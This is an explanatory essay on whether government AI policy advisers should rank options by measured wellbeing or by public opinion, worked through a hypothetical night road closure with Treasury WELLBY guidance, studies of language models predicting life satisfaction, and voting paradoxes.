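# When AI policy advisers should follow measured wellbeing and when they should follow what the public says it wants

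## The question an AI policy adviser faces

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that analyses policy options for a government and makes recommendations, but has no legal power to decide. Several governments now use systems that do some or all of this work. An adviser can rank options by how much they would improve people's lives or by what people say they want, and the two rankings sometimes conflict.

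A hypothetical city is considering closing a noisy road to traffic at night. Its AI adviser estimates that the closure would raise residents' life satisfaction, which is measured by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The city also polls the residents, and 60% oppose the closure. The council wants the adviser to recommend whether to close the road.

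The adviser's figure is an example of measured wellbeing, which is an estimate of how well off a policy leaves people. It is based on survey answers about how people's lives are going. (A common unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year.) The poll records an expressed preference, which is what people say they want in votes, polls, consultations or answers about what they would pay. The two can differ, since the estimate probably comes from surveys with no question about this road, and the poll doesn't measure how anyone's life would turn out. The residents may be wrong about how much better they would sleep. They may also care about things that a life-satisfaction score misses, or dislike the council deciding when they can drive home.

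### The advisers governments use now

The system that fits the definition most closely is the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet AI Advisor, which the country's Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before ministers. They link it to global best practice and national priorities, then present recommendations drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The technology site tbreak (2026) relayed a report that the system also connects new topics to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, which brings the software close to doing more than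 advising. Emirati specialists quoted in the newspaper Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* ("Emirati experts", 2026) said that the software would not replace people in making decisions, and one called for clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that an AI system would join the Cabinet as an advisory member. *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, published in The National, reprinted its goals, which were to support decisions, analyse them immediately, provide technical advice and make policies more efficient. These goals concern how government works, and an efficient government could still either close the road or leave it open. The 2026 announcement goes further by naming four kinds of impact and referring to national priorities. But it does not weight the four, define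 "social" impact or list the approved inputs, and its account of the adviser does not mention citizens' opinions. A resident could not tell from it whether the adviser would take account of better sleep or of what the 60% want.

The UAE is still moving fast. Later in September, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform (software that carries out chains of tasks with little prompting), according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) reports that by late November the UAE had enlisted 17 partners to transform half of government operations within two years.

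British officials have a more modest tool, Policy Atlas, from the research and innovation foundation Nesta, which searches for evidence on what other places have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports 10 pilot users at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care, and mentions more groups elsewhere. An official types in a question, and a language model suggests narrower ones. The software then searches an index of more than 250 million research publications and, in testing, another of roughly 18 million policy documents. It screens the results and extracts the problems, interventions and outcomes. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes the end product of an early version as a "blueprint" of the best-evidenced interventions. The published aim is to find what works, but the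 official who types the question decides which goal the interventions should serve.

Other British tools handle opinion. The UK government's Consult analyses thousands of responses to a public consultation in hours. Parlex finds what members of parliament have said on a subject, and the government rolled it out to the Cabinet Office and No 10 in November 2025. An official working on the night closure could therefore have both a blueprint that favours it and a dashboard showing that residents are angry about it.

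In the United States, the tools are general assistants that officials can also use for policy work. California began piloting one of them, Poppy, on 29 September 2025 (California Department of Technology, *Poppy*) and opened it to departments across the state on 1 July 2026. Poppy puts ten models on one platform, and GovTech lists policy research, drafting and data analysis among its uses. The department's *Terms of Use for Poppy* (2025), which cover the pilot, describe access to information and services "in alignment with the State's mission and values". That phrase probably wouldn't rule out any recommendation on the night closure.

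North Dakota's Legislative Council uses AI for a narrower job, summarising bills. Meta's Llama 3.2 summarises more than a thousand each session, in hours instead of months, according to Wolsky in *North Dakota Legislative Council adopts Meta AI to speed bill summarizations*. Prairie Public (2025) quoted an assurance that a human always double-checks and edits the output. The stated benefits are saved time and data security. The summaries don't make recommendations, but a legislator who reads only the summary of a bill depends on what it includes and omits.

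The more detailed statements of aims were written by the companies that make the models. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, contrast Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which sets out the ideal of a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", with OpenAI's Model Spec, which relies more on explicit directions and a hierarchy of instructions. They add that the US federal government does not measure how a deployed model's reasoning compares with the public's. Some use never appears in an official register. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When the campaign group AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister (*Could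 AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*).

### Four points at which advice takes a side

In the systems above, a human makes the final decision, as officials often stress. But an AI adviser can tilt that decision well beforehand through the options it lists, the outcomes it measures, the weights it gives them and the recommendation it makes, so the human's final say is less reassuring than it sounds.

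The adviser should start with the list of options. Besides closing a road, a city can reduce its noise by laying a quieter surface, lowering the speed limit or banning only lorries. If the adviser lists just "close" and "do nothing", the 60% appear to want the noise. A lorry ban might win most residents' support and keep most of the gain in sleep, which would largely remove the conflict. Several of the British officials and former officials whom Policy Atlas and Kanders interviewed hoped that AI would add ideas from abroad, and a former Cabinet Office deputy director complained of the "parochial nature of UK policy". But a search tool can only list schemes that somebody has written up, so it will miss one that a small town tried but never published. Frazier and Reddie warn that a congressional office could also miss or dismiss different options depending on whether it relied on Claude, Grok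 or ChatGPT, but they do not measure this risk.

Then somebody has to choose the outcomes. For the night closure, these might include decibels, sleep, life satisfaction, ambulance times, shop takings and traffic on the next street over. A tool that extracts outcomes from existing studies is limited to those the researchers chose to measure. If traffic engineers measured only noise and journey times, the council will see only those.

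The same thing happens when the material is text. In an experiment presented in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. One was an automated pipeline that sent each document to a language model with fixed instructions. It produced 473 labels for passages and 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes reduced to nine under criteria that the researchers wrote. In another method, experts built the themes themselves from a chatbot's labels and ended with 12. The researchers found no technical criterion for choosing a method, and they acknowledged the effect of the merging criteria, writing, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". All four methods found the same core areas, such as human rights and security, so the danger is mostly to marginal themes, but these can matter.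 In a consultation on the night closure, "I would be afraid to walk down an empty street" could become its own theme or be absorbed into "safety".

Weights are where a little arithmetic helps. Suppose 10,000 people live in the area. The 4,000 nearest the road would each gain 0.3 points of life satisfaction, and the other 6,000, who would have to drive the long way round, would each lose 0.05. The gains total 1,200 points and the losses 300. An adviser that adds up points recommends the closure by a wide margin, while one that counts winners and losers recommends against it, by 6,000 to 4,000. Both have used the same data and neither has made a mistake. For the sum to tip the other way, each lost point would have to count for more than four gained ones, and no survey can reveal whether it should. (In a real city the opponents and the losers need not be the same people, which makes things harder.)

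A score that looks technical can also contain hidden weights. In the early version of Policy Atlas that Nesta describes, a language model rates each intervention from one to five for strength of evidence and again for predicted impact. A five for evidence means a robust randomised trial with a large sample. A five for impact means "strong causal evidence", and a one means speculative claims. As described, the impact score depends at least as much on how strong the evidence for an effect is as on how large the effect is. Cities rarely randomise road closures, so a small, thoroughly trialled measure could outrank a closure for that reason alone. Nesta stresses that its ratings are at an early stage and that it is still building tests of their reliability.

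The last step is the recommendation, which can change even when the evidence does not. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts an official might write, asking for evidence-based answers that acknowledged uncertainty. In one test, switching the politician to be addressed from the centre-left SPD to the centre-right CDU, or the reverse, changed which policy position the evidence "most strongly supports". Similar switches elsewhere had no such effect, so the tests show that this can happen but not how often. Models may also have political leanings of their own. How much this matters depends on whether officials still weigh the evidence themselves. One health department user of Policy Atlas reported saving a lot of time on finding evidence but none on understanding and weighing it, an encouraging sign that the user still did that work. A minister who receives a finished recommendation on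 every agenda item has less reason to do it.

### Delegates and trustees

Elected politicians faced a version of this choice long before anyone could automate it. On 3 November 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected to parliament for Bristol, spoke to the city's electors about whether he should obey their instructions. Henry Cruger, who had won the other seat, had told them that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke disagreed. He said that constituents' wishes "ought to have great weight", but that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". One of his reasons was that parliament reaches its conclusions by debate, and if members must follow instructions, people who may be three hundred miles from the arguments decide the matter before the debate starts.

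Political scientists now call Cruger's kind of representative a delegate, who does what constituents say they want, and Burke's kind a trustee, who does what he or she judges best for them. An adviser built as a delegate would tell the council to leave the road open, because 60% of residents want it open. An adviser built as a trustee, with life satisfaction as its standard of what is best, would recommend closing it.

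The comparison is useful but imperfect. Burke's judgment was supposed to draw on everything that came up in debate, whereas an estimate of life satisfaction draws only on what people's survey answers reflect. It also matters whose delegate the adviser is, since it could act for just one person. One idea from a Nesta workshop on AI and policy design was to create "preference profiles" for ministers, which AI could use to give a first reaction to a proposal on the minister's behalf.

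Burke could also be voted out. He took positions on Irish trade and on relief for Catholics that many in Bristol disliked, and in 1780 he gave up the contest for the seat when it was clear he would lose. The voters' power to remove a government is one source of its legitimacy, meaning its right to decide for people who disagree with the decision. If an elected council closes the road against the wishes of 60% of residents, they can at least vote it out. The adviser faces no election, so the council has to answer for the adviser's list of options and its weights as well as for the closure, including any weights that nobody on the council has seen.

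## Measured wellbeing and the argument for following it

A council that wants to follow measured wellbeing needs a figure for how much the night closure would improve people's lives. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives British officials a standard way to produce one.

### From a survey answer to a sum of money

Measured wellbeing comes from survey answers. Since April 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). It also asks whether the things they do feel worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. Analysts mostly use the life-satisfaction answers, partly because many earlier studies did, which makes the results easy to compare.

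Nobody who answers has to think about traffic. The analyst connects the answers to noise afterwards, by matching respondents to the noise where they live and fitting an equation of this kind:

life satisfaction = a + b × noise + c × income + d × health + … + error

The key number is b, the gap in life satisfaction between people who live with the noise and otherwise similar people who don't. For daytime aircraft noise above 55 decibels, the Treasury cites a b of −0.147, from a study that followed the same people over several years and allowed for many other circumstances. For comparison, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, on top of the effect of losing the wage.

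The analyst then multiplies the change in points by the number of people and the number of years to get WELLBYs. Suppose a version of the night closure affects 20,000 people and raises their life satisfaction by an average of 0.05 points, after subtracting the losses of those who have to drive further. If the effect lasts three years, the closure is worth 0.05 × 20,000 × 3 = 3,000 WELLBYs.

The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a low value of £10,000 and a high value of £16,000, all in 2019 prices. The closure's benefit is therefore £39 million, with a range of £30 million to £48 million, before the usual discounting of later years. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the low value starts from the price the government already puts on a year of life in full health, and the high value starts from studies of income. These studies estimate how much life satisfaction an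 extra pound buys, which can be used to calculate how many pounds it would take to buy a whole point. The less income affects people's satisfaction, the more a point appears to be worth, and the Treasury warns that values are very sensitive to this.

State of Life, a consultancy that carries out such valuations, adjusted the figure for inflation since 2019 and got £15,300 in *Social impact made simpler* (2024). In June 2026, an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. Reeves pointed to the 2021 document and announced no revision (Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026)).

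The range from £10,000 to £16,000 understates the uncertainty in the estimate, because the 0.05 is uncertain too. We can get 0.05 by ignoring the drivers and assuming that the closure spares 6,800 of the 20,000 residents noise as harmful as aircraft noise. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of aircraft noise runs from 0.069 to 0.225 points, so the same assumption gives about 1,400 to 4,600 WELLBYs. The benefit is then between £14 million, at £10,000 per WELLBY, and £73 million, at £16,000.

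That covers only the statistical error. Daytime aircraft noise also differs from lorry noise at night, and in 2021 the Treasury had no British evidence on how noise from any source other than aircraft affects life satisfaction. Even for aircraft noise, it prefers the environment department's estimates of damage to sleep, health and productivity. Analysts may use the wellbeing figure as a sensitivity test but may not add it to the main estimate, because that could count the same harm twice. An adviser that followed the guidance closely would not present 3,000 WELLBYs as its main figure.

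### Wellbeing valuation in the 2026 Green Book

British departments that propose significant public spending must follow *The Green Book* (2026), which the UK government updated in February 2026. It ranks valuation methods from most to least reliable. Analysts start with market prices. For things without a good market price, they turn to generic prices established by earlier research, such as the social cost of carbon. *The Green Book* then covers revealed preference, which infers a value from what people do (a study might compare house prices on noisy and quiet streets), and stated preference, which asks people what they would pay. It describes wellbeing valuation last. It warns that stated-preference answers are often biased or inconsistent, and that analysts should use the method only when they lack robust data on behaviour. It gives no such warning about wellbeing valuation, but covers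 it in only a few paragraphs and leaves the price of a WELLBY in the 2021 guidance.

The Green Book contrasts the two survey methods by their questions: "how much are you willing to pay?" and "how satisfied are you with your life?" A wellbeing survey uses the second question and never asks people how much noise, or anything else, has affected them. The analyst estimates that effect statistically, so the values are based on people's experiences rather than their predictions.

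Anglian Water, a water company, has valued the harm from flooding using both measured wellbeing and what customers say they would pay. Its researchers matched survey answers to flood records and found that sewage inside the home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point for six months. After several further steps, the WELLBY method valued this at £145,220 per property. Asking customers what they would pay to reduce the risk gave £101,500. The wellbeing figure was also higher for the two other kinds of flood. HM Treasury suggests that this is because the wellbeing figures came from people who had been flooded, while the other figures came from people asked to imagine the risk. People who have never had sewage in their home may not know how bad it is. But the researchers acknowledge that something else about the flooded areas could have lowered the life satisfaction scores.

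The Treasury doesn't expect the two methods to agree, except for people whose stated preferences perfectly match what would maximise their own life satisfaction. It also says that wellbeing surveys are poor at capturing small changes in risk and the value people place on things they never use, such as a distant cathedral. If the night closure delayed ambulances by a minute, somebody might eventually die as a result, but the danger would affect almost nobody's life satisfaction beforehand. The adviser would have to value that risk separately.

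The Green Book also does not allow decisions to rest on a single score. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that includes risks, effects on different groups and things nobody can price, and it tells analysts not to reject a scheme only because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold.

### The argument for ranking policies by wellbeing

Some economists would give measured wellbeing a much larger role. Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard made the case in *A happy choice* (2020). In outline it runs:

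1. Government exists to improve people's lives.
2. Life satisfaction is the best available measure of how well people's lives are going.
3. Analysts can estimate a policy's effect on life satisfaction better than citizens can foresee it.
4. So governments should rank policies by the wellbeing they gain per pound.

According to LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making*, Krekel and colleagues want to show that this kind of analysis can work for most major policy options, not just the easy ones. The Scottish Government has already used the WELLBY in an evaluation to value moving people from unemployment into work.

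"Per pound" needs some care. Suppose the closure costs £6 million, mostly in enforcement and longer deliveries. For 3,000 WELLBYs, that is £2,000 each. A quieter road surface costs £9 million and yields 3,600 WELLBYs, or £2,500 each, so the closure ranks higher. But the surface buys 600 extra WELLBYs for an extra £3 million, or £5,000 apiece. This is far below the Treasury's £13,000, and a council that maximised benefits minus costs would choose the surface. The ranking per pound gives the right answer only if the council has a fixed budget and could buy more wellbeing elsewhere with the £3 million it saves. (The surface might also please the 60% who oppose the closure, which neither calculation counts.)

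Few people would reject the opening premise outright. In their textbook chapter *Government and Wellbeing*, Layard and De Neve (2023) quote Thomas Jefferson's view that the care of human life and happiness is "the only legitimate object of good government". The word "only" is the problem, because people also expect a government to keep its promises, protect rights and treat like cases alike, even when this raises nobody's satisfaction. In their own lives, too, they sometimes choose things other than their own satisfaction. A defender can answer that rights and fair treatment make lives better in the long run, which is often true but hard to show case by case. Or the defender can treat rights as limits and rank only the policies that respect them. The second answer is safer, but a defender who gives it concedes that the ranking doesn't settle everything.

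### Whether life satisfaction is the right measure

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised the best-known objection to following measured wellbeing in the 1980s. People who have long lived with poverty or subjection learn to expect little and to be glad of small things, so their survey answers understate what they lack. An adviser that ranked policies by life satisfaction would recommend spending the money elsewhere, because helping these people would barely raise the score.

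People adapt to some circumstances but not to others. The Treasury reports that life satisfaction stays low for as long as unemployment lasts. Poor people in general don't report being content either. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, analysed answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories to the World Values Survey. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by 0.217 points with each step up a ten-step income ladder, or nearly two points from bottom to top.

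An average can't rule out that some people have given up hope, though, and those are the people Sen worried about. Residents who have lived beside the noisy road for twenty years may report life satisfaction as high as anyone's in the city. They may now sleep soundly, in which case the closure would do little for them, or they may sleep badly and have stopped expecting better. Their life-satisfaction scores can't distinguish these cases, but a survey of their sleep could.

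Another worry is that people use the scale differently. WELLBY calculations treat a move from 3 to 4 as worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and a point as meaning the same for everyone. But one resident may rate a dreadful year a 6 while another rates it a 2. Random differences mostly average out across thousands of people, and following the same people over time removes any constant tendency to score high or low. The differences distort the comparison when the people who gain from a policy use the scale differently from those who lose. In the earlier version of the closure, the neighbours gained four times as many points as the drivers lost, so such a distortion is unlikely to reverse the result, but many real policies have much narrower margins.

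Surveys also produce odd results. In the Iraqi data, many respondents' answers on income and on life satisfaction are nearly identical, so Powdthavee left Iraq out of the main comparison between countries.

Even if everyone used the scale alike, somebody would still have to decide whose points count most. The Green Book lets analysts give more weight to money that goes to poorer households. A group on half the national median income gets a weight of 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.5. The standard WELLBY gives no similar extra weight to misery, so lifting someone from 2 to 3 counts the same as lifting someone from 8 to 9.

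In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius accept that governments should promote wellbeing, but they think policy should defer to people's own values about what makes a life go well, not to an official theory of it. For example, someone who cares most about faith or duty may not regard feeling satisfied as the point of life.

Supporters of life satisfaction have a good reply to part of this. The survey question doesn't tell people what to be satisfied about, so a devout person can judge her life by her faith and a parent by how the children are doing. It therefore defers to people's values more than an index of income and health would. But it covers only the respondent's satisfaction with her own life. If a resident wants the road open because the night-shift nurses need it, her score may never reflect that. On Haybron and Tiberius's view, the council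 would find out what residents care about (quiet, sleep, the freedom to come and go) and judge the closure against those things. This differs from obeying the poll, because a poll answer doesn't fully express a person's values. It also takes more work than reading off one number, and some of the things residents care about would conflict.

Life satisfaction is still a reasonable measure despite these objections. It picks up unemployment, loneliness and illness in a way that income figures don't. But the objections show that a high score is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so an adviser should also report some specific outcomes, such as sleep.

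### Whether analysts can see further than residents

The case for trusting analysts is that people are often wrong about what will make them satisfied. An analyst with data on thousands of people who have been through a change has an advantage over someone trying to imagine it. The Treasury recommends wellbeing valuation partly for situations where people "systematically and materially mis-predict" how a change will affect them, and the floods may be one such situation.

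That advantage depends on the analyst having found a cause and not a correlation. People beside busy roads may be poorer, sicker or more isolated than people on quiet streets, and less satisfied for those reasons. The equation can adjust for income and health, but not for things nobody recorded. Cause can also run the other way. If cheerful people volunteer more, volunteering can appear to make people cheerful.

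So the Treasury grades the evidence. It has most confidence in randomised trials and in natural experiments such as lottery wins, which change people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to how satisfied they were. It has less confidence in one-off comparisons of people who chose their situation, and almost none in very small trials of trivial measures. It says only a few wellbeing studies reach the top grade. The evidence on unemployment is among the best, because surveys that follow people over time and studies of factory closures reach the same conclusion.

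The evidence for the night closure is much weaker. No study covers it directly, and the council would struggle to run one. In Powdthavee's data, answers within the same income group have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, a survey comparing this road with a similar one would need almost 30,000 people on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points, but only 20,000 live there. The council could still detect a larger effect on the people closest to the traffic, or measure sleep, which should respond more directly.

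Residents also know things that a national average leaves out, such as who works nights and which street the lorries will use instead. The premise is therefore convincing for common, well-studied events but doubtful for an unusual local scheme. An adviser could show this by stating, next to each WELLBY figure, what kind of study it came from.

### Targets and experts

A wellbeing measure that works well when nothing depends on it can become unreliable once it affects budgets. If departments received money for raising life satisfaction, they could survey people in summer, ask cheerful questions first or favour groups whose scores are easiest to raise. Residents could also distort the results: someone who wanted the road closed, and knew that a low score would close it, would have a reason to report low satisfaction.

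At present the main protection is that the general survey never mentions the policy, so residents can't easily tell which decision their answers might affect. This works only while the survey stays separate from the decision, which is a reason to leave it with an independent statistics office rather than the department that wants the money.

An AI adviser can make measured wellbeing misleading by choosing the scheme with the highest estimate, even if nobody manipulates the data. Suppose it screens 100 equally good schemes, and each estimate has a random error of about 0.02 points. On average, the best-looking scheme will appear 0.05 points better than it is, which is as large as the assumed benefit of the night closure. This overestimate grows with the number of schemes the adviser compares. Officials can correct it by re-estimating the chosen scheme's effect from new data.

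In *Happiness economics as technocracy*, Singh and Alexandrova (2020) attack the programme of Frijters and colleagues more broadly. They reject its assumptions that policy should rest on facts about a factor's net effect on happiness, that experts should run wellbeing policy centrally, and that only people who don't value happiness can credibly object to such a policy. They want a science and policy of wellbeing that is pluralistic, sensitive to context and open to participation.

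*Be Happy* (Fabian and Pykett, 2021) explains that "nudges", such as keeping cigarettes out of sight in shops, attract less of this criticism because they leave every option open and are supposed to help people do what they themselves prefer. That defence doesn't cover policies that aim directly at people's states of mind, and the night closure also takes an option away. Fabian and Pykett think wellbeing policy is easier to justify when it uses "boosts", which teach people what psychologists have learned and leave them to use it. A boost here might be a clear account of how night noise affects sleep.

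Supporters of wellbeing policy can point to elections. George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020), a study of four decades of European general elections, found that national wellbeing explained more of the variation in governing parties' vote share than the usual economic indicators did. An MP cited the same pattern in the Commons exchange with Reeves in June 2026. If voters reward governments under which they are satisfied, a government that raises satisfaction is hardly imposing a goal they don't share.

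This fairly answers the claim that the public has no interest in the measure, but it doesn't show much more. Satisfied people may simply be kinder to whoever is in office. And voters who like the results of good government may still want to decide about their own road.

Wellbeing research itself gives that wish some support. Layard and De Neve describe a study of Switzerland, where some cantons put far more decisions to referendums than others. After allowing for personal circumstances, residents of the most democratic cantons were 1.2 points more satisfied, on a ten-point scale, than residents of the least democratic. Almost all of the benefit went to Swiss citizens rather than foreigners, who couldn't vote. A later study followed reforms that moved decisions from municipalities to cantons. Life satisfaction fell by 0.06 points relative to places without the reforms, and by twice as much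 where people already had little direct democracy.

That fall is slightly larger than the 0.05 points the night closure is supposed to add. The council can't subtract one from the other, because the Swiss reforms moved power permanently and the closure is a single decision. But if a government regularly overrode residents on the advice of a wellbeing model, the overriding itself might lower wellbeing and offset some of the gain from its policies. An adviser that counts effects on sleep but leaves out this possible loss is not fully following measured wellbeing.

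### How well language models estimate wellbeing

Everything so far assumes that an analyst has survey data. An AI adviser could skip the survey and ask a language model to guess how satisfied people would be with and without the closure. This would be quick and cheap, and especially tempting in places that have no surveys.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tested how well language models predict people's life satisfaction. They took 64,000 people from the World Values Survey, 1,000 in each of 64 countries, and gave four models a description of each person, including income, health, education and sense of freedom. The models were older versions of Claude, GPT, Gemma and LLaMA. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression that the researchers fitted to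 80% of the sample and tested on the rest. The regression had a slight advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same survey, but any government that has such a survey can run the regression too.

The models did worst with people who scored 4 or below, the people it is most important for a wellbeing policy to identify. They gave too much weight to education and too little to income and freedom. They also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access, and they understated differences between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, countries' actual scores ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models typically put them within half a point of it.

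The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* describes an experiment in which researchers gave four models fabricated papers claiming, for example, that people who hear unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. The researchers then asked about things between these extremes that no paper had mentioned, such as keeping a dragon. Three of the models shifted their predictions smoothly according to how close the wording was to each end of the scale, while Claude's predictions barely shifted. Sensitivity to wording is a danger in a policy adviser because new schemes have little research behind them. A model might predict benefits from a "quiet streets" plan because of the word "quiet", without evidence about the plan itself.

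Supplying the missing facts helps somewhat. When the researchers added a sentence telling Claude that life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors there shrank but did not disappear. Its predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence did not mention that region.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still classify people in a smaller group poorly. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that medical language models classified people in a Danish survey of 19,000 with almost 94% accuracy. Their macro F1 score, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was only 73%. The gap suggests that the models did much worse on whichever group was smaller.

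Powdthavee's 2026 study tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In all six models' answers, satisfaction rose with income, though a little too steeply, at 0.24 to 0.28 points per step against 0.22 among real people. The answers still varied too little, with a spread within income groups 24% to 60% smaller than among real people. But the models correctly showed more variation among the poor than among the rich, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched that pattern more closely than a regression trained on the survey. An adviser could use such output to decide where to send human interviewers, but could not safely use it to count the very dissatisfied, since the models often got that number wrong.

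All these tests measure whether a model can describe people as they are. The council needs to know what would change if it closed the road, and the evidence on whether models can predict such changes is mixed. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies published after its training data ended. But they systematically overstated the size of the effects.

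Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment testing 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate change. The models matched people's answers nearly as well as regression did, but their estimates of the effects were off by roughly 9 percentage points, against 4 for regression. How well a model matched answers barely predicted how well it estimated effects. When the researchers picked the prompt that best reproduced the answers of untreated people, the estimated effects got worse in eight cases out of nine. The models were small and already old, and the outcomes were climate beliefs and actions. Newer models might do better on life satisfaction, but someone would have to test them against real policy effects to find out.

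If a model exaggerated the benefits of the closure, the lorry ban and the new surface by the same factor, it would still rank the three correctly. But all three would look too good beside a mental health clinic whose estimate came from a real trial, and ranking options by wellbeing per pound requires that comparison. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that language models are not valid substitutes for asking people. For the night closure, an adviser would do better to find the aircraft study, show the council its wide interval and say that nobody has measured the effect of lorries at night.

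## Expressed preferences and predictions of them

The council could instead go by what residents say they want. In a poll, 60% said they oppose the night closure. A vote, a call for written comments or a survey of what people would pay for quiet nights might each have given a different answer.

### Votes, polls, consultations and prices

A vote has the clearest authority of these methods, because everyone eligible can take part and the count settles the matter. But it carries little information about what voters want. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* calls the signals that voters send their representatives "coarse (sometimes downright obtuse)", since elections are decided by a few big issues and the winners work out the rest. If a councillor won on housing and taxes, the result doesn't show whether voters want the road closed. A referendum on the closure would be more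 specific, but it would give the same weight to a resident who lies awake every night as to one who drives the road twice a year.

A poll needs only a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents answer, the margin of error on the 60% is about three percentage points. Real samples are rarely random, so pollsters give extra weight to groups that seldom respond. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the result as a snapshot of unreflective opinions on a fixed set of answers. A resident who first hears of the closure from the pollster counts as much as one who has read the traffic plan. The wording also affects what residents consider. "Should the council close the road at night?" makes them think of detours, while "Should the council stop night traffic so that residents can sleep?" makes them think of the neighbours. Neither question lets them say that the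 road should be closed only to lorries.

In a consultation, people reply in their own words, so they can give reasons, report local facts and propose something officials haven't thought of. But respondents choose themselves. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) looked at three governments that asked the public about AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. More than half of Colombia's came from academics, so an adviser can learn almost nothing from them about what Colombians in general think.

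Some respondents may be bots. In 2023 the UK government consulted on smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. The health department identified 90,835 (76%) as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all the bots targeted one question, on restricting sales of disposable vapes, and opposed the restrictions. Four in five of the valid respondents supported them. If everyone answered that question, roughly four in five submissions opposed the restrictions before the department removed the bots.

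Asking people what they would pay is the only one of these methods that puts a number on how strongly they feel. But their answers also depend on how much money they have, so a rich resident's mild irritation can count for more than a poor resident's misery. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* says that such surveys also generally take people's values as given and don't ask about the reasons behind them. A resident who answers "nothing" because she thinks the council should pay for quiet streets is recorded the same way as one who doesn't mind the noise.

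### When majorities run in a circle

Even if everyone answered, understood the question and told the truth, "what the public wants" might still depend on how the council counted the answers. Suppose it is choosing between the closure, a quieter road surface and no change. Ana lives beside the road and wants as much quiet as possible. Ben would like quiet but drives home at night. Cara doesn't mind the noise and wants to spend as little as possible, and the surface costs more than the closure.

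| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Closure | New surface | No change |
| Ben | New surface | No change | Closure |
| Cara | No change | Closure | New surface |

Ana and Cara prefer the closure to the new surface. Ana and Ben prefer the new surface to no change. Ben and Cara prefer no change to the closure. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority votes between pairs of options can't rank the three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

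Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the council first votes between the closure and the surface, the closure wins, then loses to no change. If it first votes between the surface and no change, the surface wins, then loses to the closure. An AI adviser that proposed the order would have the same power.

The same thing can happen in a whole city. Say 40% of residents share Ana's ranking, 35% share Ben's and 25% share Cara's. A poll on the closure alone, like the one the council has, finds 60% against it, so no change wins. If residents vote for their favourite option instead, the closure wins with 40%. If each resident gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, the surface wins with 110 points per 100 residents, against 105 for the closure and 85 for no change. Three ordinary ways of counting the same opinions produce three different winners.

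Majority preferences probably rarely run in circles, and often one option beats every other head to head. But a yes-or-no poll can't show whether one does, and no other method is perfect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One condition is that no single person dictates the result, and another is that the group's choice between two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third. An adviser can at least ask residents to rank the options, and can then show the council every head-to-head result.

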